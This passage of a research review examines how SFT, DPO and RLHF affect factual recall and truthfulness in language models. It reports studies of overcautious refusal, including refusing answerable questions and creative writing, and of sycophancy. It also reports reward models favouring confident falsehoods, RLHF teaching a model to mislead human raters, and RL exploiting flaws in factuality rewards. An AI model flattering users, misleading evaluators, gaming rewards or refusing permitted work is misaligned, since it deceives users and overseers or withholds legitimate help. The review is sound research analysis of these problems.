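Longer replies may explain part of the gain in PopQA scores. *Olmo 3* gives the models no solved examples and scores PopQA with "EM Recall", apparently the benchmark's usual lenient rule, which favours longer replies. The preferred answers tended to be longer than the rejected ones, by more than 500 tokens in about a fifth of the pairs before filtering. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because the developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat portions of the Instruct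 data, and the Instruct models gained at least as much as the Think models.

The later fall also looks partly like a change in answering style. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model compares a chatbot's replies with another model's. DPO raised AlpacaEval scores for all four Olmo 3 models, and reinforcement learning then lowered them for three. The exception, Think 7B, also had the smallest drop on PopQA. When the developers extended the 32B run to 2,300 steps, PopQA fell by another point and AlpacaEval by five. Four models are weak evidence for a common cause, but erased facts alone would not easily explain why PopQA fell more in the models whose chat style also got worse. The missing KL penalty may matter too, since reinforcement learning with the penalty moved OLMo 2's PopQA scores by at most 1.1 points.

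Test conditions alone can change scores by this much. The same finished OLMo 2 7B model scored 23.2 on PopQA in its own report, which used 15 solved examples, and 25.5 in *Olmo 3*, which used none. The 2.3-point difference equals the largest DPO loss in the table.

The *Olmo 3* results also include SimpleQA scores that rise under DPO, from 82.3 to 85.3 for the 32B Instruct model. These scores don't measure recall, because the model could search the web. Without search, the finished 7B Instruct model answered 3.3% correctly.

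### Longer answers and more refusals

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about limiting SFT examples to facts the pretrained model can already recall, but it also tests the same official Olmo 3 Instruct 7B checkpoints on long answers. The researchers asked each checkpoint for biographies of 500 people and checked each one statement by statement, as in FActScore.

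| Biographies | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, out of 500 | 9 | 200 | 229 |
| Supported statements | 4,638 | 5,230 | 4,860 |
| Share of statements supported | 30.7% | 45.7% | 51.8% |
| FActScore, refusals counted as fully supported | 34.7 | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| FActScore, refusals left out | 33.5 | 43.8 | 49.1 |

The last row is calculated from the others. Becker and colleagues score a refusal as a perfect answer, whereas the original FActScore leaves it out of the average. With Becker and colleagues' scoring, DPO almost doubles the score. With refusals left out, DPO adds about ten points, and some of that gain probably comes from refusing to answer questions about the obscure people on whom the SFT model made the most mistakes.

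Greater caution can't fully explain the higher score after DPO. The DPO model wrote 300 biographies instead of 491, yet they contained 13% more supported statements in total. They must also have contained more supported statements about those 300 people than the SFT model's biographies did, because the SFT model's total for all 491 was lower. But the DPO model's biographies were longer, at about 38 statements each instead of 31, so an SFT model that had learned to write more might have included many of the same facts.

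A second test, WildHalu, shows the effect of length more clearly. Its questions cover 500 people, places and other things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The checkers used Google Search for evidence. The model rarely refused to answer at any stage (7 times after supervised fine-tuning, 25 after DPO and 29 after reinforcement learning). DPO raised the number of supported statements from 6,939 to 7,566, but unsupported statements rose proportionally more, so the supported share fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.6%. Reinforcement learning then lowered the number of supported statements to 7,235 and raised their share to 78.5%.

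These results make it harder to read the PopQA drop as forgetting. The model scored 16.5 on PopQA after SFT, 20.7 after DPO and 14.1 after reinforcement learning, but its long answers after reinforcement learning still contained more supported statements than the SFT model's on both tests. If it declined short questions about obscure subjects as readily as it declined to write biographies, its PopQA score would be lower. But refusals can't be the only influence on PopQA, because DPO raised the PopQA score even though it greatly increased refusals in biographies.

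### Why studies disagree about TruthfulQA

DPO raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.3 to 12.2 points in all six models for which the Allen Institute reports them. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, reported a fall. They used about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people chose between chatbot replies based on helpfulness and harmlessness. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B to reproduce the preferred replies, then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO.

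Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods. This appears to be a relative fall, not 25 percentage points, because guessing among the four or five options would give 20–25%, and the paper's caption describes a truthfulness that "slightly decreases". For example, a model that fell from 32% to 24% would lose a quarter of its score and end up near chance.

Much of the disagreement comes from different baselines. The Allen Institute measured its gains relative to the SFT model. Li and colleagues measured their 25% fall relative to the pretrained model, and SFT caused most of it, so that figure does not estimate the effect of adding preference training after SFT.

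Results for the preference stage itself still conflict. The most likely explanations are differences in the preference data and the scoring. GPT-4o rated truthfulness and honesty explicitly for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, whereas the HH comparisons had no separate rating for truth. Model size doesn't explain the conflict, since OLMo 2 1B is smaller than any model in the study by Li and colleagues and still gained 4.3 points under DPO. Nor does the algorithm, since Li and colleagues used DPO as well as PPO.

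Li and colleagues gave no solved examples and asked the model to pick one answer. The Allen Institute gave six solved examples and scored the model with MC2, which is the probability it gives to the true answers as a share of the total it gives to all the listed answers. DPO widens the gap in probability between better and worse answers, so it could raise MC2 even when the model's first choice stays the same.

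Lambert and colleagues also tested a model that helps separate the two explanations. NVIDIA built Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, using reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to human ratings. In the Allen Institute's tests, Llama scored 66.8 on TruthfulQA (MC2) and Nemotron scored 62.6. This suggests that MC2 can fall under preference training too, which makes the choice of preference data look more important. However, this is a single model, and Meta had already preference-trained the Llama model that NVIDIA started from.

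Whatever the cause, Tülu 3 70B gained its 12.2 points on TruthfulQA in the same stage in which it lost 2.3 on PopQA.

### Results from human feedback

Nemotron is also the closest example in these tables to RLHF with PopQA scores from before and after training. It scored 36.4, compared with 46.4 for the Llama model it started from. Taken at face value, that is a larger loss than at any stage in the first table. But its AlpacaEval win rate doubled from 33% to 66%, which suggests a big change in how it writes. Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores in their comparison come from models failing to follow the format of the solved examples. A model that answers a trivia question with an essay could lose many points that way. MMLU fell much less, from 85.3 to 83.8.

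Older results from OpenAI used only human preferences. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's InstructGPT announcement, reports TruthfulQA scores of 0.22 for GPT-3, 0.21 for the SFT models and 0.41 for the RLHF models, with each figure combining several model sizes. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as a near doubling, relative to GPT-3, of answers that were both truthful and informative, so the gain did not come only from more refusals. Human preferences therefore don't always lower TruthfulQA scores, and what the labellers reward may matter more than whether they are human.

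The same announcement reports a less favourable result for RLHF on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. GPT-3 invented information in 41% of its answers, the SFT models in 8% and the RLHF models in 17%. These tasks don't measure parametric knowledge, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. But the announcement's results together show that, compared with SFT alone, RLHF can make a model better at avoiding popular misconceptions and also more likely to add information that isn't in the prompt.

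OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, although the RLHF model's confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. These averages don't prove that RLHF leaves knowledge unchanged, because the report gives no score for an SFT checkpoint. SFT could have lowered the average by three points and RLHF could have raised it again. Exams also test reasoning, and recall is easier when the answer is listed among four or five options.

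### How far a stage comparison can show cause

The scores in the first table come from checkpoints that developers selected. They tried several learning rates, and for Olmo 3 several amounts of preference data, and kept the versions that did best on their tests. For Tülu 3, those tests included PopQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Other DPO runs on the same SFT model may have lowered scores more.

The SFT-only baseline also depends on the dataset, and a weak dataset leaves preference training more room to raise scores. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on three public SFT datasets with the same training settings. The model's average score on a set of benchmarks that includes MMLU and TruthfulQA was 60.0 with one dataset, 62.6 with the Tülu 3 data and 65.2 with another.

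*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that SFT for the Olmo 3 Instruct models began from the Think SFT checkpoint. Between that checkpoint and the Instruct SFT checkpoint, the 7B model's PopQA score fell from 20.8 to 16.5. The drop came from more SFT and the loss of written reasoning at test time, and it is as large as the gain from the DPO that followed.

*Olmo 3* includes some properly controlled comparisons, but only on MMLU and other tests that mix knowledge with reasoning. In one, the developers trained two copies of an early 7B Think model that scored 76.1 on MMLU. The copy given more SFT on preferred answers from Qwen3 32B dropped to 72.6. The copy trained with DPO on the same answers, paired with rejected ones, scored 75.5, still slightly below the starting model. The DPO copy did better because of the contrast with worse answers, since training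 on the preferred answers alone lowered the score.

Another experiment compared reinforcement learning with and without the preference stage, DPO, before it. The 7B Think model scored 74.9 after SFT and 74.8 after DPO. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 77.4 when it followed SFT directly and to 77.9 when it followed DPO. Almost all of the gain on this test therefore came from reinforcement learning, and DPO was hardly needed. Each score comes from a single evaluation, so the half-point difference between the last two could be noise.

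The developers also varied the preference data for an early Instruct model that scored 67.6 on MMLU. Its score stayed at 67.6 after DPO with an updated set of GPT-judged pairs, but rose to 69.4 after DPO with the older OLMo 2 pairs. The measured effect of DPO on a knowledge test therefore depends partly on the preference dataset.

The evidence suggests that DPO with machine-generated preferences has little effect on short-answer recall. After DPO, PopQA scores barely changed in six models, fell by 2.3 points in one and rose by about 4 points in the Olmo 3 family. In three of the four Olmo 3 models, the next training stage erased most of the gain or more than all of it. Changes in response length, format and willingness to answer could explain much of these differences. The evidence on RLHF with human preferences is even thinner, because none of these sources reports closed-book recall scores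 for the same model after SFT and again after RLHF.

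## Do human preferences reward true answers?

Few recall scores exist for models trained on human preferences, so the next best evidence is the training signal. A rater choosing between two answers may know the fact, look it up, or judge by how the answers sound. The reward model learns whatever features of an answer predict the rater's choice. Truth can be one of these features, but only to the extent that the reward model can distinguish true answers from false ones using what it learned in pretraining. Length, confidence and agreement with the user are much easier to detect.

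### When a false answer outscores a true one

Suppose a reward model gives 0.6 points for truth and 1.0 for length and confidence. If the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*, the short reply "George Eliot" scores 0.6, while a confident paragraph naming Charlotte Brontë as the author scores 1.0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.4 points means that about 60% of raters would choose the false paragraph.

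In theory, fully optimized RLHF multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Suppose the SFT model gives a short true answer 70% of the time and a false paragraph 30%, and $\beta$ is 0.2. If 60% of raters prefer the false paragraph, its reward is about 0.4 higher. Training then multiplies its odds by $e^{0.4/0.2}$, or about 7.4, which raises its share from 30% to 76%. If 60% had preferred the true answer instead, the false paragraph's share would have fallen to about 5%. Unreliable raters can therefore still train a truthful model, as long as their mistakes aren't biased towards the false answer.

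The outcome also depends on what else the model can produce. Here the SFT model sometimes gives a long, confident and true answer as well:

| Answer | Score | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and true | 0.6 | 60% | 3% |
| Long, confident and false | 1.0 | 30% | 13% |
| Long, confident and true | 1.6 | 10% | 84% |

With the same raters, the share of true answers now rises from 70% to 87%. The raters' preference for confident answers does the most harm when the model can't easily produce the right name.

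Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. Applied to false answers, and in the notation used here, it reads

$$p_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_{\text{false}} - m_{\text{true}})}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the SFT model's chance of answering falsely, $m_{\text{false}}$ and $m_{\text{true}}$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its false and true answers, and $Z$ is the average over all its answers. Falsehood grows if $m_{\text{false}}$ is the larger. The factor $p(1-p)$ limits the change when the SFT model is already nearly sure. In the two-answer example, a model that starts at 1% false ends at only 7%. The proof assumes perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

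### What raters notice

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much factual errors matter to raters. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group scored the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

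The researchers then had models write either assertively or cautiously, using instructions hidden from the crowdworkers, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more. Assertiveness scores correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, although this may be because better answers seem more assertive. Many of the tasks supplied the facts in the prompt, so the study tests how well raters detect errors rather than how well models recall facts.

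Raters do give some weight to truth, however. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH dataset by 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the human rater chose. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose a more truthful answer. They were also more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's own beliefs, and this feature was consistently among the best predictors. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points.

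The same team tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant of that year, on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored an answer that argued for the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but lost to it 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. This is close to the invented example, in which a true answer loses when stated briefly but mostly wins when well developed. The false answers were unusually hard to beat, though, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

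### Agreeing with the user

A model that tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy is *sycophantic*. Sycophancy can make a model state a falsehood even when it can still recall the truth. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that five AI assistants could all attribute correctly, then asked the assistants to analyze each poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting it. On TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

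All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, and many researchers blamed the feedback. Later results are more mixed. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a false belief and, for each question, generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions and the corrections a higher average score on most of them. When the researchers sampled several answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward model scored endorsements higher and fell on the rest. A PPO-trained version of the model was more sycophantic overall than the SFT version.

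Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined human choices directly in three datasets. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters across five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it. The choice of raters and the instructions they receive clearly matter a good deal.

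*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the older view. It measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models. One test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. Tülu 3 8B did so 50.9% of the time after SFT and 45.1% after DPO, while OLMo 3 7B's rate rose from 60.5% to 63.8%. Across three tests and three models, the preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

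These models were not trained with RLHF, and the preferences used to train Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 came mostly from machines. Other language models that had been through preference training also wrote much of the SFT data, so human preferences could have entered that way. The result therefore doesn't contradict the PPO finding, but it does mean that a chatbot's sycophancy is poor evidence about RLHF unless its SFT checkpoint was less sycophantic.

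### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, then trained it with PPO against a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. People had three minutes per question to judge answers from before and after the PPO training. Their approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points while accuracy barely changed, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

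Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original training set-up had serious faults. The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, and the reward model never received the story at all. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the original reward models.

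In another test, the researchers truncated the text again, as in the original setup, but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information can therefore explain why the model learned nothing true, but its tendency to mislead seems to have needed other conditions too.

Both experiments test reading, but the repair is also relevant to recall. On closed-book questions, a reward model may well be able to identify the author of *Middlemarch* from its own pretraining. For an obscure novel, it is probably closer to the reward model that was not given the story, and can do little more than score how plausible the answer sounds.

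### Ranking answers by truth

Developers can instead base the preferences on factual accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people from a Llama model, used software to check every claim against Wikipedia, and treated the more accurate biography in each pair as the preferred one. This method gives up to 45 pairs per person, or about 13,000 in all, without human labels. They also built pairs from answers to medical questions, and trained on both kinds of pairs with DPO.

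A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on fact-checked pairs was tested on people and medical conditions outside its training set. Compared with Llama 2 Chat, which had gone through ordinary RLHF, its error rate was 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical answers. Of the methods tested, including SFT, only DPO on these pairs both raised the number of correct statements and lowered the number of incorrect ones on both tasks. Since the people and conditions were new, the extra correct statements probably came from facts the model already stored.

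The same kind of checker ranked the training pairs and scored the test, so part of the gain could reflect the checker's quirks. *Mask-DPO* (2025), a later variant, adds a second checker for evaluation to guard against this. Tian and colleagues did confirm that nearly all the statements in the biographies were still relevant.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on truer preferred answers can make it less truthful. They trained Llama 2 7B in several ways to write biographies, then tested it by having it write about 183 people.

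| Training | FActScore | Correct statements per biography | Wrong statements per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieved documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO preferring those biographies to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

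The biographies written with retrieved documents scored 55.4, far higher than the model's own, but they contained facts the model hadn't learned. DPO apparently trained it to write that kind of detail without teaching it the facts. Preferred answers from another model don't always have this effect, since DPO on Qwen's answers raised Olmo 3's PopQA scores.

FLAME's full method, applied to Llama 2 70B, uses the model's own answers as SFT examples for factual prompts and human answers for the rest, then adds fact-ranked pairs to the usual DPO pairs. Compared with standard SFT followed by DPO, it raised the FActScore for biographies by 5.6 points. On general instructions, a language-model judge preferred its answers to the baseline's 51.2% of the time, so helpfulness hardly changed. On unfamiliar subjects, the model tended to give less detail or decline to answer. Because the baseline also used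 DPO, the 5.6 points are not a gain over SFT alone.

Rewarding truth during reinforcement learning is harder, because the model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward as it trains. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding the share of true statements encourages short, vague answers. For example, "George Eliot was a novelist" would score 100%. Adding credit for detail encourages true statements that don't answer the question. Checking each statement is also too slow for a training run that needs scores continuously. The paper therefore proposes a new reward for long answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the loss of quality by combining its factual reward with an ordinary preference reward and a penalty for excessive length.

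### What perfect raters could not convey

Even perfect raters would leave out some information, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much better one is. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that this can matter greatly. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of skills, and later training as learning which skill to apply to which question. The model can't tell all the questions apart, so it must use the same skill for many of them.

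Their simplest example has three questions that the model can't tell apart. Here it is with numbers filled in:

| Skill | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

A skill earns two points for the best answer to a question and one for the second best. Standard RLHF favours the skill with the most points, which is A, although C is more valuable. C's answers are always close to the best but never the best, and the rankings don't record how close they are.

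The general theorem covers any pretrained model and any method that learns from error-free comparisons. For each combination, there is some goal on which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. The theorem does not show that developers' actual goals are of this kind. Random disagreement among raters can help, because a 60–40 split indicates a smaller gap between two answers than a 90–10 split does, but only if the disagreement follows a known and suitable pattern.

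The theorem has little bearing on short factual questions. If every answer is either right or wrong and raters may declare a tie, each comparison reveals the full difference in value. The skill with the most points, counting a tie as half a win, then also has the most right answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest ties as a remedy where success is all-or-nothing. The problem returns for biographies that mix true and false statements, or when declining to answer counts as better than an error but worse than a correct answer. A small number of numerical scores would largely solve it. The theorem also assumes that raters make no errors, which is a separate problem.

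### Would better-equipped raters fix this?

Much of the evidence that raters fail to reward true answers comes from people working without help. Sharma and colleagues barred their raters from using the internet to study how non-experts judge answers. These raters still tended to choose the correction over the misconception, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Many could presumably have found out which was right with a search engine.

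Cost is a weaker objection to fact-checking than it seems. Tian and colleagues cite a price of about $2,000 for people to check 505 biographies, or about $4 each. At that rate, checking four to nine answers to each of Ouyang and colleagues' 33,000 reward-model prompts would cost roughly $0.5–1.2 million, and short answers should be cheaper to check. Software like that used for FLAME would cost even less but could add its own errors.

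Raters can miss mistakes even when they have tools for checking. In a programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, people had ten minutes per program to run the model's code and write their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before reinforcement learning and 47.9% of those it wrote afterward. However, the training based its reward on only the two easiest tests and truncated about a third of the problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if the reward came from careful checking.

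Even raters who know which answer is true can prefer a false one if they give truth too little weight. Tülu 3 averages four ratings, so a false answer rated 1 for truthfulness and 5, 5 and 4 on the rest (an average of 3.75) would beat a true answer rated 5 for truthfulness and 3 on the rest (3.5).

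## Why can supervised fine-tuning teach a model to invent facts, and does reinforcement learning correct it?

A model can learn to state falsehoods from example answers that are all true. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman explained how this happens in an April 2023 lecture and argued that reinforcement learning could help. Leo Gao had similarly argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that a model copying a person's examples becomes overconfident if the person knows facts the model hasn't learned, and underconfident if the model has learned facts the person doesn't know.

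### Schulman's argument

According to a report on the lecture by The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman treats a pretrained model as a store of facts, and SFT as teaching the model a procedure for turning those facts into answers. Suppose an SFT example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already stores that fact, it learns to output what it has stored. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the model learns to produce a name it has not stored. It may then answer other questions the same way, producing plausible falsehoods that researchers call *hallucinations*.

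Goldberg (2023) gives a longer version of the argument and also describes the opposite mistake. An example that answers "I don't know" when the model does know teaches it to withhold facts. People who write examples can't see what the model has stored, so they will make both mistakes. Using another language model to write the examples has the same problem, because that model stores different facts than the one being trained.

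In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own answers. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. Nobody needs to know what the model has stored, because it gets the most reward on average by answering the questions it usually gets right and abstaining on the rest. Schulman conceded that OpenAI's reward models at the time gave a poor signal for this, since they learned only which of two answers people preferred.

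The argument holds only if examples with unknown answers change how the model treats other questions, and trainers have no good way to find out what it knows. The model must also be able to tell roughly when it is likely to be right. The reward must make abstaining better than a bad guess, and the model must sometimes abstain during training so that abstaining can be rewarded. Experiments confirm that training on unknown facts does harm, but they also show that trainers can find out a good deal about what a model knows and use it to improve SFT. Much reinforcement learning has also used rewards that encourage guessing.

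### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model with no earlier fine-tuning. They used questions built from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model knew, they put each question in ten few-shot prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt: its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as Unknown (36% of the questions) if all 170 answers were wrong, HighlyKnown (24%) if the most likely answer was right in all ten prompts, MaybeKnown (23%) if it was right in only some, and WeaklyKnown (17%) if only random samples were ever right.

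They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large training sets with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested them on questions about other facts. The model learned the known examples quickly and the Unknown ones slowly. After 5–10 epochs (passes through the training data), it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones, and its test accuracy peaked. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from the training set would have made almost no difference. By 50 epochs it had learned everything, and its accuracy had fallen. A simple formula fits the results well:

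$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and Unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is Unknown, learning that half should cause a drop of about 4.2 points. The measured drop, from 43.0% to 38.8%, was the same size.

A copy trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. A copy trained for just as long on HighlyKnown facts stayed above 98%. The harm also spread to kinds of questions not in the training set, so training on examples about where places are could increase errors about who founded a company. This supports Schulman's claim that the model learns a general habit, although the test can't show whether the old facts were no longer stored in the weights or had only become harder to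 recall.

Developers can avoid most of this harm by stopping training early, but that is harder when the training set mixes many tasks with different best stopping points. The experiment tested one model, and only on short answers. Gekhman and colleagues did not test DPO, but the same problem seems to have occurred in the FLAME run in which DPO favoured biographies full of unfamiliar facts and accuracy fell sharply.

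The model scored highest when trained on MaybeKnown facts, which it only half knew. Its accuracy on the whole test was 43.6%, compared with 40.5% after training on HighlyKnown facts. Roughly three quarters of the advantage came from other MaybeKnown facts, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts was also higher, at 12.1% instead of 9.0%. SFT can therefore improve recall or harm it, depending on which facts the examples contain.

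### Why obscure facts do harm even when the model has seen them

Fine-tuning examples can cause this problem even when they contain no new facts. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) trained a model on an artificial language in which some subjects appeared often and most appeared rarely. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions, using only true facts from its pretraining data. Fine-tuning on the most common subjects gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest, even though the model could reproduce the rare facts in their original form.

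They explain this through *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Take the question "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" A model can use the name to retrieve a stored fact, or it can use the word "occupation" to guess something common, such as "actor". For a transformer with a single layer, Ghosal and colleagues prove that each fine-tuning step changes the attention scores according to

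$$\Delta(\text{attention to the name}) \;\propto\; s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}$$

where $s_{\text{rel}}$ measures how much the name helps to predict the right answer and $p_{\text{rel}}$ how much the wording of the question helps. If the model has stored the fact only weakly, the wording helps more, the difference is negative and attention moves away from the name. All questions about occupations share that wording, so the model also pays less attention to the name in every other question of that type. The stored facts are still in the weights, but they contribute too little to determine the answer. Strongly stored facts survive a larger shift than weakly stored ones.

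An experiment tested this in real language models with two training sets from PopQA, in which every answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One set covered popular subjects and the other covered obscure ones. The test questions had other answers, so repeating a training answer could not help. A pretrained 7-billion-parameter model answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. In Llama 2 7B, attention to the subject's name was also lower after training on obscure subjects, as the theory predicts.

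The gap was small for the most popular test subjects and wider when the test included less popular ones. Training on obscure facts was therefore a poor way to improve recall of obscure facts. In a broader test, training on a random half of the questions worked nearly as well as training on the popular half, so including some well-known facts seems to prevent most of the damage. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' results reasonably well, because the popular half of a dataset contains both half-known and thoroughly known facts.

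Attention may not be the whole explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which models that learned a new fact became more likely to produce the words of its answer in unrelated contexts.

### Teaching abstention with SFT alone

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown examples, which made up half of the training set, with "I don't know". The table gives results at the best stopping point as shares of all test questions, calculated from the paper's figures.

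| | Trained on the real answers | Trained to reply "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Wrong | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| Declined | 0% | 41.3% |

The second copy's share of right answers was 6.7 points lower than the first copy's, and its share of wrong answers was 34.6 points lower. Assuming it would otherwise have answered like the first copy, about 16% of the answers it declined to give would have been right, compared with 62% of those it gave. The model evidently had an imperfect internal signal of when it was likely to be right. Schulman was correct to assume this, but here SFT was enough to train the model to use that signal. The new labels also prevented the damage from long training, since accuracy on attempted questions was still 61.8% after 50 epochs.

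Becker and colleagues apply the same idea to full-length answers in a method called Recall Rewrite. A stronger "teacher" model splits each example answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The pretrained model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of its questions receive a supporting answer and no more than two receive a contradicting one. The teacher then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen3 4B, about 79% of the factual claims remained.

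They tested the method on OLMo 3 7B with a small set of 3,468 conversations. They compared it with ordinary SFT on the same conversations and with the Allen Institute's official model after all its training stages.

| | Ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite | Official model after DPO and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildHalu: share of statements supported | 77.9% | 82.7% | 78.5% |
| WildHalu: supported statements | 7,830 | 6,730 | 7,235 |
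| Biographies: share of statements supported | 37.3% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| Biographies: supported statements | 5,347 | 3,730 | 4,860 |
| Biographies declined, out of 500 | 3 | 120 | 229 |

Training on better SFT data gave higher precision than the later stages in one test and lower precision in the other. In both tests, it produced fewer true statements than ordinary SFT. The official model also started from different and much larger SFT data, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of DPO and reinforcement learning.

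A controlled experiment with Qwen3 4B supports Schulman's account more clearly. Becker and colleagues trained three copies on the same prompts, with the same 302 refusals in each training set. In the other 1,777 examples, the factual claims were all known to the model, half known or all unknown. The three copies declined to write 214, 13 and 4 of the 500 biographies, respectively. The model learned to decline often only when all the claims in the other examples were known. The share of supported statements was 51.8% with only known claims and about 39% in the other two cases. The examples with only unknown claims were also shorter, which may have affected the comparison.

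The model also learned to refuse too often. In RefuNQ, a test in which half the questions mention things that don't exist, Qwen3 4B refused 51% of the unanswerable questions after ordinary SFT and 79% after Recall Rewrite. The published precision figures imply that it also refused about 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing.

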